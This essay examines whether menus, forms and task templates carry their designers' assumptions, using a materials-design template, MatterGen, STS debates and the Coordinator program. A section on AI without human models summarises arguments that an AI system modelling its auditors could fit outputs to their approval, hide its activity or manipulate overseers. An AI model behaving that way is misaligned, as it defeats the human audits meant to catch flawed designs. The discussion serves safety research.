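# Values Embedded in Menus, Forms and Task Interfaces, and Whether Restricted AI Inherits Them

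## Background: menus, forms and AI systems kept to one domain

Menus, forms and task templates limit people to the kinds of answers or requests that a designer chose in advance. Examples include a tax return, a drop-down list of reasons for returning a parcel, and a search page with five filters. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how technical objects and social life shape each other, argue that such lists reflect their designers' assumptions about who the users are and what they are trying to do. Separately, some AI safety researchers have proposed AI systems that work in a single technical field and contain no representation of people. Somebody must still give such a system its tasks. A menu seems to allow this without giving the system any information about people, but if the scholars are right, the menu may itself convey its designers' assumptions about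 them.

### A template with three menus

Suppose that a laboratory runs an AI system that designs crystalline materials, and that users can reach it only by filling in three slots and typing a target number for the goal:

| Slot | What the user can pick |
|---|---|
| Goal | magnetic density; band gap; bulk modulus |
| Material class | oxide; nitride; metal alloy; other |
| Constraint | low supply-chain risk (preselected); no lead or cadmium; no constraint |

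Magnetic density is roughly how much magnetism a material has in a given volume, the band gap is the energy an electron needs before the material conducts, and the bulk modulus measures resistance to being squeezed from all sides. A user can ask for an oxide with a bulk modulus of 300 gigapascals and low supply-chain risk, but not for a plastic, a coating safe for a toddler to chew, a part a village workshop could repair, or two goals at once. Excluding "other", the menus allow 27 combinations, which the user can vary further only by changing the typed number.

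The list behind each slot is an *option set*, the fixed list of choices that an interface offers. Users cannot request anything that is not on it. The whole request is a *template*, a set of fixed slots that the user fills from option sets or with typed values such as numbers. Low supply-chain risk is the *default*, the option that takes effect if the user changes nothing. "Other" is a *residual option*, an entry for cases that the list did not cover. In this template, it records that a user wanted something that was not listed, but not what the user wanted. A box where users could describe their problem in their own words would accept *free text*. The preselected constraint expresses a *designer's assumption*, a conscious or unconscious belief about users or their purposes. Here the belief is that users will want to make the material in quantity and will have to buy the ingredients on a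 world market. A physicist who needs one crystal for one experiment may not care about supply-chain risk.

Some existing software is close to this. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen, a Microsoft model that starts from a random arrangement of atoms and refines the elements, their positions and the repeating lattice step by step until it has a plausible crystal. The team trained it further on structures labelled with a given property, so that users can steer it by supplying the value they want. The project's documentation, *MatterGen*, lists ready-made models for five single properties: the chemical elements involved, the crystal's symmetry, magnetic density, band gap and bulk modulus. Two more models each take a pair of properties, and one of them combines magnetic density with a score for supply-chain risk. A user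 of the ready-made models can therefore ask in one step for high magnetic density at low supply-chain risk, but not for a wide band gap at low supply-chain risk. Anyone may add a property, but they must enter its name in the source code, add a column of values to the training data, rebuild the dataset, write a configuration file and train the model again. This limits the choice of new properties mainly to people with data and computing power.

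The supply-chain score expresses a human concern in technical form. It is a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. Zeni and colleagues count a material with a score below 1,500 as low-risk. They asked their model for a score of 1,250 and a magnetic density of 0.2 per cubic ångström. Cobalt and gadolinium, which often occur in magnets with supply problems, almost disappeared from the results. In the invented template, a user who never looked at the third row would probably lose most cobalt compounds in the same way, and might not find out why.

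The goal slot is also incomplete. According to the same paper, a usable permanent magnet needs high coercivity (resistance to losing its magnetisation), a suitable magnetic order and a suitable critical temperature as well. The team's request covered none of these. A specialist knows to check them afterwards, but a user who takes "magnetic density" to mean "good magnet" will not.

### The case for AI without human models

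A *human model* is a representation inside an AI system of what people want, believe, approve of or do. Much safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities across most fields, relies on human models because human values are hard to write down and seem easier to learn from what people say, choose or approve. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should put more effort into approaches that avoid human models. Both held positions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, and Kumar also worked at DeepMind.

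Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. In their example, an AGI system is to design the mass transit network of a new city. Its operators are not sure that it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data for made-up cities, some of them outlandish, and inspect the results. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the operators should now build what the system proposes for the real city depends a good deal on whether it contains a human model. After a limited look, people may approve a design that they would not want on reflection, and a system that models human approval may have fitted its designs to that approval. The operators cannot detect this by looking harder at the designs, because the system has learnt to satisfy their judgement. If the system knows about transit but nothing about its judges,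 the fact that a design looks good is better evidence that it is good.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a system produces 100 transit designs, 30 of them good, and every good design passes the audit. If the system has no model of its auditors, perhaps one bad design in ten passes by luck, which is 7 out of 70. A design that passes then has a 30/37 chance of being good, about 81 per cent. If the system has learnt what auditors like, and seven bad designs in ten pass as a result, that is 49 out of 70. The chance that a passing design is good drops to 30/79, about 38 per cent, even though the auditors are just as careful. A system with a model of people might also design better networks, since passengers are people, and Kumar and Garrabrant do expect its outputs to be good in many ways. On these numbers, though, 75 of every 100 designs would have to be good before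 the operators could trust a pass as much as they could without the human model.

Kumar and Garrabrant make the point using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who drills on past papers instead of learning the material, so that the exam score increasingly reflects skill at passing rather than knowledge. They also concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. Operators who reject a flawed design will adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds this selects for designs that get past them. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a human model can shape every step of the system's own search.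 No experiment backs this reasoning, and how much it matters depends on how much easier it is to produce a bad design that looks good than a good one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that, because developers may have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, it would be better for a faulty system to hold little information about human preferences. In their toy example, a sign error makes a system minimise what it should maximise, which does less harm if its objective is about solving puzzles than if it is about what people value. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide its activity or exploit what its overseers miss. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". If a system accurately encodes people's values and acts to satisfy them, outsiders can also threaten those values to control the system.

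A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described the plainest proposal for such a system, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools, which let them examine its internal workings, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. This report uses the wider term *domain-restricted AI* for any AI system that its developers train and use in only one technical field, ideally without human models. MatterGen, whose base model was trained on 607,683 crystal structures, is a modest example, although Kumar and Garrabrant had far more capable systems in mind.

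Hubinger did not think the restriction was enough by itself. A model confined to its own field might still create models with a broader scope, and the most capable STEM systems might, in the limit, acquire goals that conflict with people's. He hoped such developments would be easier to prevent in systems that do not model humans. A system for protein folding or nanotechnology could bring large economic gains and perhaps cures for major illnesses, but he noted that it could not help align later AI systems with human values, because its safety comes from not representing humans at all.

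### How to give such a system a task

Kumar and Garrabrant note that without human models, either humans alone or systems without human models must turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on knowledge of people. Ordinary language is poorly suited to specifying such tasks. Phil Hayes (1980) explained in *Expanding the Horizons of Natural Language Interfaces* that a listener has to make assumptions about a speaker's intentions to interpret an utterance, and that speakers rely on this when they leave out whatever the shared context makes obvious and, often, do not ask directly for what they really want. To act well on the request "something like steel, but lighter, for a wheelchair frame", a system needs to represent the person who sits in the chair and the person who lifts it into a car, and needs some idea of what either can pay. A system that handles such requests competently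 has acquired a human model, or something close to one.

With the template, the user does this work before the system receives anything, reducing the wheelchair to "metal alloy", a number and perhaps a constraint. These entries leave out the people, so considering them is left to the user and whoever wrote the menus.

Computer scientists had an earlier and more practical reason to prefer menus. *Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding* (Tennant, Ross and colleagues, 1983) starts from the problems with PLANES, a program that took typed English questions. When it failed to understand a sentence, users concluded that many other sentences would fail too. They could not tell whether the database lacked the information or the program lacked the grammar, and they often kept rephrasing questions that could not have worked in any wording. The team, at Texas Instruments, built NLMenu instead. Users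 assembled a question by picking words and phrases with a mouse, and after each choice the program displayed only the words its grammar allowed next. Nobody could enter a sentence outside the program's coverage, which the team called a "0% failure rate". In pilot studies with a database of parts and suppliers, every subject solved every problem. Some would have phrased their questions differently but did not mind.

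That rate covers only the questions that people could enter. If no sequence of menu items can express a person's question, the log of requests does not record it and it does not count as a failure. Hayes, who wanted interfaces to combine pointing with language, held that even layered menus are less flexible and expressive than a description in words. This loss is harder to repair for a domain-restricted AI than it was for a database. Kumar and Garrabrant remark that explicit specifications usually leave out things that people care about. This is one reason researchers want machines that can work out what a person meant, but a system without human models cannot fill in what the menu omits.

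### Three questions inside one

Does such a menu, then, inherit its designers' assumptions, and the AI system with it? The word "inherits" runs together three questions:

1. Does the menu reflect its designers' assumptions about users and their purposes?
2. Does the menu change what people ask for?
3. Does the menu give the AI system information about people?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The preselected constraint in the materials template reflects a belief about buyers and markets, but it doesn't change any requests if everybody in the laboratory would have chosen low supply-chain risk anyway. A list in alphabetical order expresses no belief about users, but it will still change what they ask for if they tend to pick the first item. Neither the belief nor the change in requests has to reach the AI system. MatterGen receives supply-chain risk as a number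 attached to crystal structures, without the worries about mines and trade that led somebody to include it, though Kumar and Garrabrant suspect that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the people who set them. However, a developer who trained a later version on the log of requests would give it a record of what people want, even if the menu had never influenced any user.

Each of these questions needs different evidence. Whether a menu reflects its designers' assumptions depends partly on what it could mean for a list to carry a belief or a value, which is a theoretical question, and partly on where particular options came from, which design records, source code and interviews with developers can show. Studies of value sensitive design, a method for deliberately building chosen values into technology, are relevant to whether designers can do better than their unexamined assumptions.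 None of this can establish that a menu changes what people ask for. That requires comparisons, ideally experiments that put the same question to similar people with different lists or with none. The dispute over The Coordinator, an office message program that asked users to label their messages by type, and AlphaFold Server, a working scientific AI with a fixed menu, are relevant to both questions. The literature on forms offers little direct evidence on whether a menu gives an AI system information about people, because its subjects were clerks, patients and office workers rather than machines that learn. That evidence has to come from what a particular system receives, in training and with each request, and from what it could infer from that.

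## Theory: can a technical object carry values?

Saying that a menu holds its designers' assumptions attributes to an object something that ordinarily belongs to people. Scholars of technology have long argued over whether this makes sense, mostly using bridges, factory machines and power stations as examples. Their arguments apply fairly well to menus, and one applies better to menus than to bridges.

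### Winner's two claims

Much of the dispute goes back to *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay that the American political theorist Langdon Winner published in 1980 and later reprinted in a book (Winner, 1986). By politics, Winner means arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He opposed the common view that technologies are neutral tools, good or bad only in how people use them. He also opposed social scientists who look only for the interests behind a technology. He thought it necessary to study those interests, but objected that if they explained everything, the features of the object itself would not matter.

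One of Winner's two claims is that the design of a particular device can settle a dispute within a community. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who was fighting the iron moulders' union at his reaper factory in Chicago, installed new moulding machines that unskilled workers could run, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone. Winner, following the historian Robert Ozanne, attributes the purchase to the fight with the union, since efficiency cannot explain it.

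Such an outcome can arise without anyone intending it. For decades buses, buildings and pavements kept many disabled Americans out of public life, and Winner attributes this to neglect rather than malice. His longest example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Two scholars who examined the controversy concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner argues that agricultural research had favoured large farms for so long that such a machine was the likely result. Most menus resemble the harvester more than the moulding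 machines, since a designer can leave repairable village parts out of a materials template without meaning to harm village workshops.

Winner also claims that some technologies are political by nature, because choosing them means choosing a certain way of organising people. In the strong version of this claim, the technology makes particular social conditions a practical necessity. Whoever owns an atomic bomb, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, must put it under a centralised, rigid chain of command. In the weak version, the technology only fits some social arrangements better than others. Advocates of solar energy, for example, call it well suited to democracy because communities can own and understand small local systems, but they don't claim that it makes anyone democratic.

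A menu falls somewhere between the two. In practice, somebody has to decide what goes on a closed list, and users cannot overrule that decision by typing something else. But a company, a committee of users or a public vote could all maintain the same list. Central control is probably the cheapest arrangement, so menus are compatible with it in Winner's weak sense.

Winner adds that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a system, and lose it as their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. The same happens to option sets. Once a laboratory has labelled its data and trained its models for three goals, adding a fourth is far harder than it would have been at the start.

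### The dispute over the Long Island bridges

The example that made the essay famous takes up only three of its paragraphs. About two hundred low overpasses cross the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner relies on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official responsible for them, and writes that Moses chose the height to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, but poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, could not get there along these roads. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. On this account, Moses built his prejudice into overpasses that remained in use after his death.

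In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) found that the story of Moses's motive rested on two conversations in Caro's book. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges and used a yardstick to measure one, which was eleven feet high at the kerb. Joerges knew of no earlier source.

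He raised more serious doubts about the effect. Parkways throughout the United States excluded buses and lorries, with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses whatever the height of the bridges. People could also reach the shore by Long Island's existing railway and dense network of ordinary roads. Jones Beach nevertheless stayed white, and Joerges thinks that black families had many reasons to go elsewhere. Moses himself wrote in a 1951 report that a fare of 80 cents each way was driving poorer families to crowded Coney Island instead.

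None of this acquits Moses, whom Joerges calls a "structural racist" and an undemocratic scoundrel. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, measured overpasses for an article titled *Robert Moses and His Racist Parkway, Explained*, and reported that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower on average than those on comparable parkways of the period. This supports Caro's account of the motive, but it does not answer the objection about the effect, because the low bridges could not exclude any more buses while a rule already kept them off the road. The bridge story therefore conflates whether the design expressed a prejudice with whether it changed who reached the beach, and the same two questions arise about a menu.

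Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied to Joerges in the same issue of the journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*. Woolgar belongs to the constructivist wing of technology studies, which treats an object's properties and effects as matters of interpretation and dispute. Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, remarks that this outlook seems incompatible with the field's many examples of objects that shape behaviour. Berry (2015) recalled on a mailing list for historians of computing that Woolgar and Cooper printed a bus timetable at the end of their article, which they had considered publishing alone as the "shortest definitive refutation ever published".

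They did not rest their case on the timetable, however. In passages quoted in Joerges's *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), they deny that anyone is close to establishing what Moses intended. They call the story an urban legend and "essentially inconcludeable", and they accuse Winner of constructing his account of the bridges to keep out arguments like theirs.

Joerges answered that he had never offered a final version of events and that his own account was also open to dispute. He rejected the label "urban legend" because legends have no author or supporting documents, and this story has both. He called it a parable, a kind of story that teachers need but should use carefully. He objected mainly to Winner's theory, which he thought doubtful for any technical object, whether or not the bridge story was true. He also argued against endless ambivalence, because people who have to decide what to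 do about a real bridge must agree on some version of the facts.

Woolgar and Cooper's scepticism is most persuasive about motives, because there is little documentary evidence and everyone who retells the story has a purpose. It is less persuasive about what a menu contains. People may disagree about why a materials template offers no plastics, but anyone can open the list and confirm that they are missing.

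### What remains without the bridges

Winner's argument can no longer rely on the bridges, its best-known illustration, but the moulding machines, the harvester and the inaccessible buildings each have their own evidence. In the exchange that Berry joined, the historian James Sumner thought the argument about nuclear power was a stronger answer to Winner's title question than the bridges were.

Joerges goes further, arguing on theoretical grounds that the power of a built object lies in the rights and rules people attach to it, such as who may use a road and who may change it, and hardly ever in its shape. On Long Island, one can ask whether a rule or the bridges themselves kept the buses out. That question doesn't apply to a template, because the program that displays the list of options also enforces it, so leaving an option out forbids it. The bridge story also required the parkways to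 be the only route to the beach, which they were not. A template is the only route for users who can't reach an AI system any other way. The restriction is weaker with MatterGen, since some users can train their own version. Joerges's rights and rules still matter for templates, but they concern who may edit the list.

According to AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, Winner replied to the constructivists in 1993 that by following the "relevant social actors" who shape a technology, they neglect groups that are affected by it but had no part in shaping it. This is a particular danger in studying menus, because people whose case nobody considered leave no trace in the design record, such as the minutes and emails of those who argued over an option.

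Two recent works revise Winner's argument. Kean Birch narrows politics to political economy, roughly the question of who owns, pays and profits. His conference paper *Do artefacts have political economy?* (2024) keeps Winner's scheme but changes what it classifies. It treats the bridges as a design that locks people into one political economy, advertising technology as having a political economy by its nature, and AI as merely compatible with a particular one. The journal article *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?* (2025) opens with the same question. This change of emphasis is useful for analysing menus. A goal may be missing from a materials template because no customer or funder would pay for the labelled data, whatever the designers believed about users. However, the scheme still relies on the bridges, and the paper's label for AI covers too many different systems to establish much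 about any one of them.

Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, make a larger change. They complain that most readers of Winner look only for direct effects, such as who gets under the bridge. Martin Heidegger called this the ontic level, which concerns observable facts about particular things. They want to add an ontological level, which concerns what makes political life possible. They find the beginnings of it in another essay, where Winner argues that people do not merely use telephones and cars but come to live in ways that would be unthinkable without them. They combine this with Hannah Arendt's comparison of the shared world to a table, which both connects and separates the people around it. On this reading, the bridges not only stopped buses but also, as a lasting part of the landscape, helped make segregation a normal way of life.

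If that is right, a menu could affect how its users think even when it never blocks a request. Chemists who have chosen among three goals for ten years might stop thinking of a fourth. This effect would not appear in a log of failed requests, and Longo and Coeckelbergh propose no way to measure it. They also retell the bridge story without mentioning that it is disputed, so their richer interpretation explains segregation that the bridges may not have caused.

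Longo and Coeckelbergh also describe a scale by Jenny Davis, who extended Winner's work by grading how strongly a design affects an action, from demanding or refusing it, through encouraging or discouraging it, to allowing it. In the materials template, an unlisted goal falls under "refuse", the preselected constraint under "encourage" and "no constraint" under "allow". Longo and Coeckelbergh also contrast durable objects such as bridges with social media algorithms, which keep adjusting to what users do and so, in their view, have politics in a different way. A fixed menu is like a bridge in this respect, but an AI system that its developers keep retraining on users' requests is closer to a social media algorithm, even if its menu never changes.

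### The user whom designers have in mind

Winner shows that designs favour some people over others but says little about how designers' ideas about those people get into the design. In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich explains that designers imagine users with certain skills, tastes and motives, in a world that works in a certain way, and build the object to suit. She calls the result a *script* which, like a film script, sets out who is to do what.

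One of Akrich's cases is a solar lighting kit that French designers made for users in poorer countries. The designers feared that people would damage the kit by tampering, so they gave it wires of fixed length and non-standard plugs. Those features suited a user who could not be trusted with the wiring, but they inconvenienced actual households, whose rooms differed in size and who could not simply ask a local electrician to adapt the kit. Akrich insists that a script is only a proposal, since users may ignore it or find a way around it. Researchers therefore have to compare the user assumed in the design with the actual users, and cannot infer the outcome from the object alone.

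Woolgar had looked at the same process from inside a company. In *Configuring the User* (1990) he reported on his time with a manufacturer of microcomputers, where he watched staff run user trials of a new range. By *configuring* the user, he meant defining who the user is and limiting what that person is likely to do. The trials were meant to show whether the machine suited its users. Woolgar argued that they also configured those users, because staff had to decide who counted as a proper user and which of that person's difficulties were the machine's fault. He compared the machine to a text that its makers write to encourage some readings and discourage others.

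The materials template also has a script. It assumes a user who knows what a bulk modulus is, can name a sensible target for it, wants one property at a time and intends to manufacture. A retired engineer with a cracked garden gate does not fit that description, and cannot work around the template as the households with the lighting kit could by splicing a wire. If the template is the only way to use the system, the engineer must either answer as the assumed user would or not use it.

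Akrich and Woolgar both describe how assumptions enter a design, but neither shows that the assumptions are wrong or unfair. Anyone who designs a usable object has some user in mind. The designer of a template for trained chemists, for example, is right to assume that its users have training in chemistry.

### Three sources of bias

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, defines a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. By this definition, a random fault that affects everybody alike is not bias, and neither is a consistent difference in treatment that has a good reason. The paper then sorts biases by where they come from.

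*Preexisting bias* comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the system, whether or not its designers were aware of them. An example would be a household form that offers only "husband" under "head of household". The form would be just as biased if its designers had copied the entry from a paper form without thinking about it.

*Technical bias* arises from the limits of the tools or from the way designers solve a technical problem. Suppose a drop-down list of approved suppliers shows eight names at a time in alphabetical order, and buyers rarely scroll. Suppliers with names late in the alphabet then lose business, although nobody is prejudiced against them.

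*Emergent bias* appears only in use, when knowledge, values or the users change after the design is finished. For example, a list of occupations that suited office workers in one city can become unfair when a government adopts it for a benefit that farm workers also claim. Inspecting the list when it was designed could not have revealed this problem.

The division is useful in practice because each kind of bias needs a different check. Designers can look for preexisting bias by asking where an entry came from and who is missing from the list. They can find technical bias by testing the interface, but they can find emergent bias only by rechecking the list after people have used it for a while.

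One template can combine several of these kinds. The materials template assumes an industrial buyer, which reflects a preexisting view of what materials research is for. MatterGen's ready-made models do not pair band gap with supply-chain risk, which is a technical limit. Neither is yet a bias as Friedman and Nissenbaum define it. A well-funded group that has to train another model is only inconvenienced. The case for unfairness would be stronger if poor laboratories regularly had to give up projects because they lacked computing power.

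### Neutral objects or embedded values?

Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher, thinks the word "carry" is misleading. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), he defends the *value-neutrality thesis* that technical objects do not have or contain values. He defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act, and objects do not endorse anything. He asks where the value is supposed to be in the Long Island overpasses. One can find bricks, measure the height and study the drawings without finding a value.

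Pitt's second argument is that many people make decisions that shape any finished object, each for their own reasons. Even if it made sense to speak of values in the object, there would be so many that we would learn nothing from saying it had them. For example, the entries of a menu may come from an engineer who wanted few support calls, a lawyer who wanted no liability and a manager who wanted to ship in June.

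The argument that we can't find values by looking at an object proves too much. We can't find a bridge's function in its bricks or a sentence's meaning in its ink either, yet bridges have functions and sentences have meanings. The argument that many different values were in play is better, because anyone who claims that an object embeds a value must then say which value it is and why it is that one rather than the others.

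The philosophers of technology Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes try to meet that burden in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). On their account, an object embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and its use is conducive to the value because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety if engineers built it to protect people from flooding and it is fit to do so. Van de Poel later applied the account to AI in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020), where he distinguishes the values designers intend, those the system embodies and those people realise by using it. He warns that a system that keeps adapting after release may cease to embody the values its designers gave it.

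The constraint slot of the materials template shows where the two positions differ. Suppose its designers preselected "low supply-chain risk" to keep manufacturers from depending on a few mines, and that this option does steer results towards materials with many suppliers. Suppose they also added "no lead or cadmium" to protect health, but a labelling error in the training data makes the option useless. Finally, suppose nobody on the team thought of repair in a village workshop, so the list has no entry for it.

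| Feature of the list | Pitt | Van de Poel and Kroes |
|---|---|---|
| "Low supply-chain risk", preselected; works as intended | No value in the list; the designers valued secure supply | The list embodies secure supply |
| "No lead or cadmium"; has no effect | No value in the list; the designers valued health | Health was intended, but the list does not embody it |
| No entry for local repair; nobody considered it | No value in the list | No embodied value, whatever the gap does to users |

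They disagree only about the first row, and even there they accept the same facts about who chose the default, why, and what it does. They differ over where the value lies once the designers have left. Suppose a new operator takes over the template without knowing the reasons behind it. The default still favours materials with many suppliers, although nobody now in charge has endorsed that aim. Pitt can describe this as a lasting consequence of an old decision. Van de Poel and Kroes can say more specifically that the list is still fit for its original purpose, which a new operator would want to know before changing it. Their account seems more useful for menus, mainly because it also distinguishes an option that works from one that was only well meant.

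The last row shows its limit. On both positions the list embodies no value, but Winner would still consider it political, as he does a building without a ramp. Because van de Poel and Kroes require a design purpose, their account does not cover what designers took for granted. Under their account, a menu can therefore exclude everyone who does not fit a designer's assumption without embodying any value.

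## A menu of speech acts: the dispute over The Coordinator

Few designers have explained a menu's purpose as openly as Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores did in the 1980s. Winograd was a Stanford computer scientist known for his research on natural language. Flores had been Chile's finance minister under Salvador Allende and later chaired a software company, Action Technologies. In their office message program, The Coordinator, senders picked from a menu the kind of act each message performed. In 1993 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected that such a menu disciplines the people who use it, and the argument continued in a research journal until 1995.

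### One request, step by step

The menu came from speech act theory. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some utterances do things instead of describing them. "I pronounce you husband and wife" is neither true nor false, but in the right circumstances it marries two people. John Searle later sorted what people do with utterances into five kinds: stating that something is so, trying to get someone to act, committing oneself to act, changing a situation by declaring it changed, and expressing a feeling. The *illocutionary force* of an utterance is what the speaker does by saying it, and the wording often doesn't make this clear. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, gives the example of "It's time for lunch", which may be a statement or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom.

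The Coordinator dealt mainly with requests and promises. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) claimed that people in all times and cultures coordinate their work through these two acts. They thought most office software gave managers more information, when managers needed to see clearly who had committed to do what.

Suppose Ruth, who runs a sales department, needs a financial report from Daniel in accounts for a meeting on Thursday. The main menu lets her open a conversation with a request or an offer, or start a "conversation for possibilities", in which nobody is asking for anything yet. She picks "Request" and enters Daniel's name, a keyword that groups related conversations, and a short heading. She types whatever she likes under the prompt "What is your request?" She can then enter three dates. She sets Monday for Daniel's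 reply, so that she can still find the figures elsewhere if he refuses, Wednesday for the report, and Tuesday for an alert.

From here the program follows the exchange through a diagram of numbered states, each with a short list of possible next moves:

| Who acts | Move | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Request | 2: Daniel owes an answer |
| Daniel | Promise | 3: Daniel owes the report |
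| Daniel | Report completion | 4: Ruth has to judge the result |
| Ruth | Decline the report, because a month is missing | 3: Daniel owes the report again |
| Daniel | Report completion | 4: Ruth has to judge the result |
| Ruth | Declare satisfaction | 5: closed |

When Daniel first answers, his menu has eight entries. He can promise, decline, make a counter-offer or, if he has already done the work, report completion. The other four leave the state unchanged: he can acknowledge the message, send an interim report, commit to deciding by a certain date, or write a "free-form" note. Once he has promised, "Decline" disappears from the menu and he can back out only by cancelling, with or without a new promise. Each choice also supplies a stock sentence, such as "I promise to do as you request", and Winograd reports that a surprising number of messages needed nothing more.

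Because the program tracks the state of every exchange, it can list the conversations in which someone is waiting for Ruth, or everything Daniel has promised for Wednesday, without interpreting their messages. Winograd and Flores considered it a central design decision to leave interpretation to people and have the program handle only the labels and dates.

A Coordinator message is therefore a template with a large free-text slot, and it restricts people less than the materials template does. Ruth can ask for anything, but Flores and colleagues acknowledge that she can't leave it unclear whether she is asking. In conversation, people often make a tentative suggestion to see whether the other person will take it up. Flores and colleagues admit that a free-form message doesn't quite let Ruth do this. Since "Request" was available, Daniel can take a free-form note to mean that she chose not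 to make one. Similarly, what a residual option such as "other" conveys depends on the entries listed above it.

The programmers who adapted The Coordinator to Italian learned to avoid the Italian word for "request", because only the government "requests" and other people "invite". Flores and colleagues treat this as a difference in wording for the same universal act. It might also suggest that the English menu assumed anyone in an office, whatever their rank, could comfortably send a colleague a message marked as a request with a deadline.

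### Suchman's objection

Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, adapted Winner's title for *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), which begins with the theory of language. Searle's followers used Austin's observation that speaking is a form of action to justify a formal classification, though it could have led researchers to study how people talk. Meanwhile, scholars who analysed recordings of real conversations had found that a listener's responses partly shape the speaker's intention, even in the middle of a sentence. If Daniel winces as Ruth begins to ask him for the report, she may end up asking who else could write it. John Bowers and John Churcher had warned in 1988 that by ignoring this, designers risk "unwittingly coercing their users".

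The Coordinator avoided the problem of classifying other people's intentions by making senders classify their own. Suchman thought this presupposed either that senders already have a definite intention and merely have to name it, or that they are vague about their intentions and would benefit from pressure to be clear. Winograd and Flores had written that people are more or less unaware of their commitments as they work and could learn to do better. In Suchman's reading, the program instructs and monitors its users, and it leaves a record that members of the organisation can later use to hold each other to account.

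She explained why the choice of categories matters by drawing on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who lectured in 1966 on teenagers and their cars. Adults applied the category "teenager" to the young, while young drivers developed "hotrodder" for themselves, with their own standards for cars and their own ways of enforcing membership. People can use a classification to control others, who can resist by refusing it or making their own. She took the idea of *discipline*, training that makes people act in a prescribed way, from Michel Foucault, who described how eighteenth-century armies drilled soldiers into efficient and obedient movement. She saw The Coordinator as an attempt to apply such training to talk, and asked what was wrong with the subtle ways office workers already had of telling a firm promise from a polite one.

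Suchman also found a tension in the designers' account. Flores and colleagues offered relief from a "panicked, confused atmosphere", yet they wrote that the program had worked best where authority was stable and users felt confident of their position. She concluded that the program was a tool for reproducing an existing order, and classed it among "technologies of accountability", whose model is a ledger of debts paid and outstanding.

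Suchman's point about accountability is hard to dispute, since a list of unkept promises was one of the program's main features. Her comparison with military drill is weaker, because dates were optional, nobody had to send a labelled request, and she relied mainly on what the designers had written, not on observation of people using the program. The program also records delays by either person. If Daniel delivers on time and Ruth never responds, it shows that Ruth is holding things up.

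### Agre's grammar of action

Suchman borrowed the term *grammar of action* from Philip Agre, who trained in artificial intelligence before studying its place in society. A grammar of action sets out the parts of an activity and how they may combine, as the grammar of a language does for words. *Surveillance and Capture* (1994) describes how organisations put one into effect. Somebody analyses an activity into basic units and specifies the order in which they may occur. The organisation then gets people to arrange their work to fit, installs equipment that records each unit as it happens, and stores the records for checking, comparison and further analysis.

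The Coordinator fits this description closely. Its units are acts such as requesting, promising and reporting completion, and its grammar is the state diagram. One of the rules is that "Decline" disappears after a promise. Daniel produces the record himself by doing his work in the program's vocabulary, so no camera or supervisor has to watch him.

Suchman also cites Agre's remark that the categories of speech act theory are technical versions of words people already use. This makes the change easy to miss. Daniel has known since childhood what a promise is, but choosing "Promise" from the menu also changes the state of the conversation and puts him on a list of people who owe something. The menu has no entry for "I'll see what I can do." He can write it in a free-form note, but the conversation then stays in the same state, with his answer still due.

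### Winograd's defence from bookkeeping

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that Suchman had mistaken a tool for a complete theory of human behaviour. He agreed that no formal scheme could capture the richness of social life. But he noted that a notation for dance does not stop anyone from studying dance in other ways, and saw no reason why a diagram of requests should be different. He said computer scientists keep making up typologies because the programs they know how to write cannot work without them.

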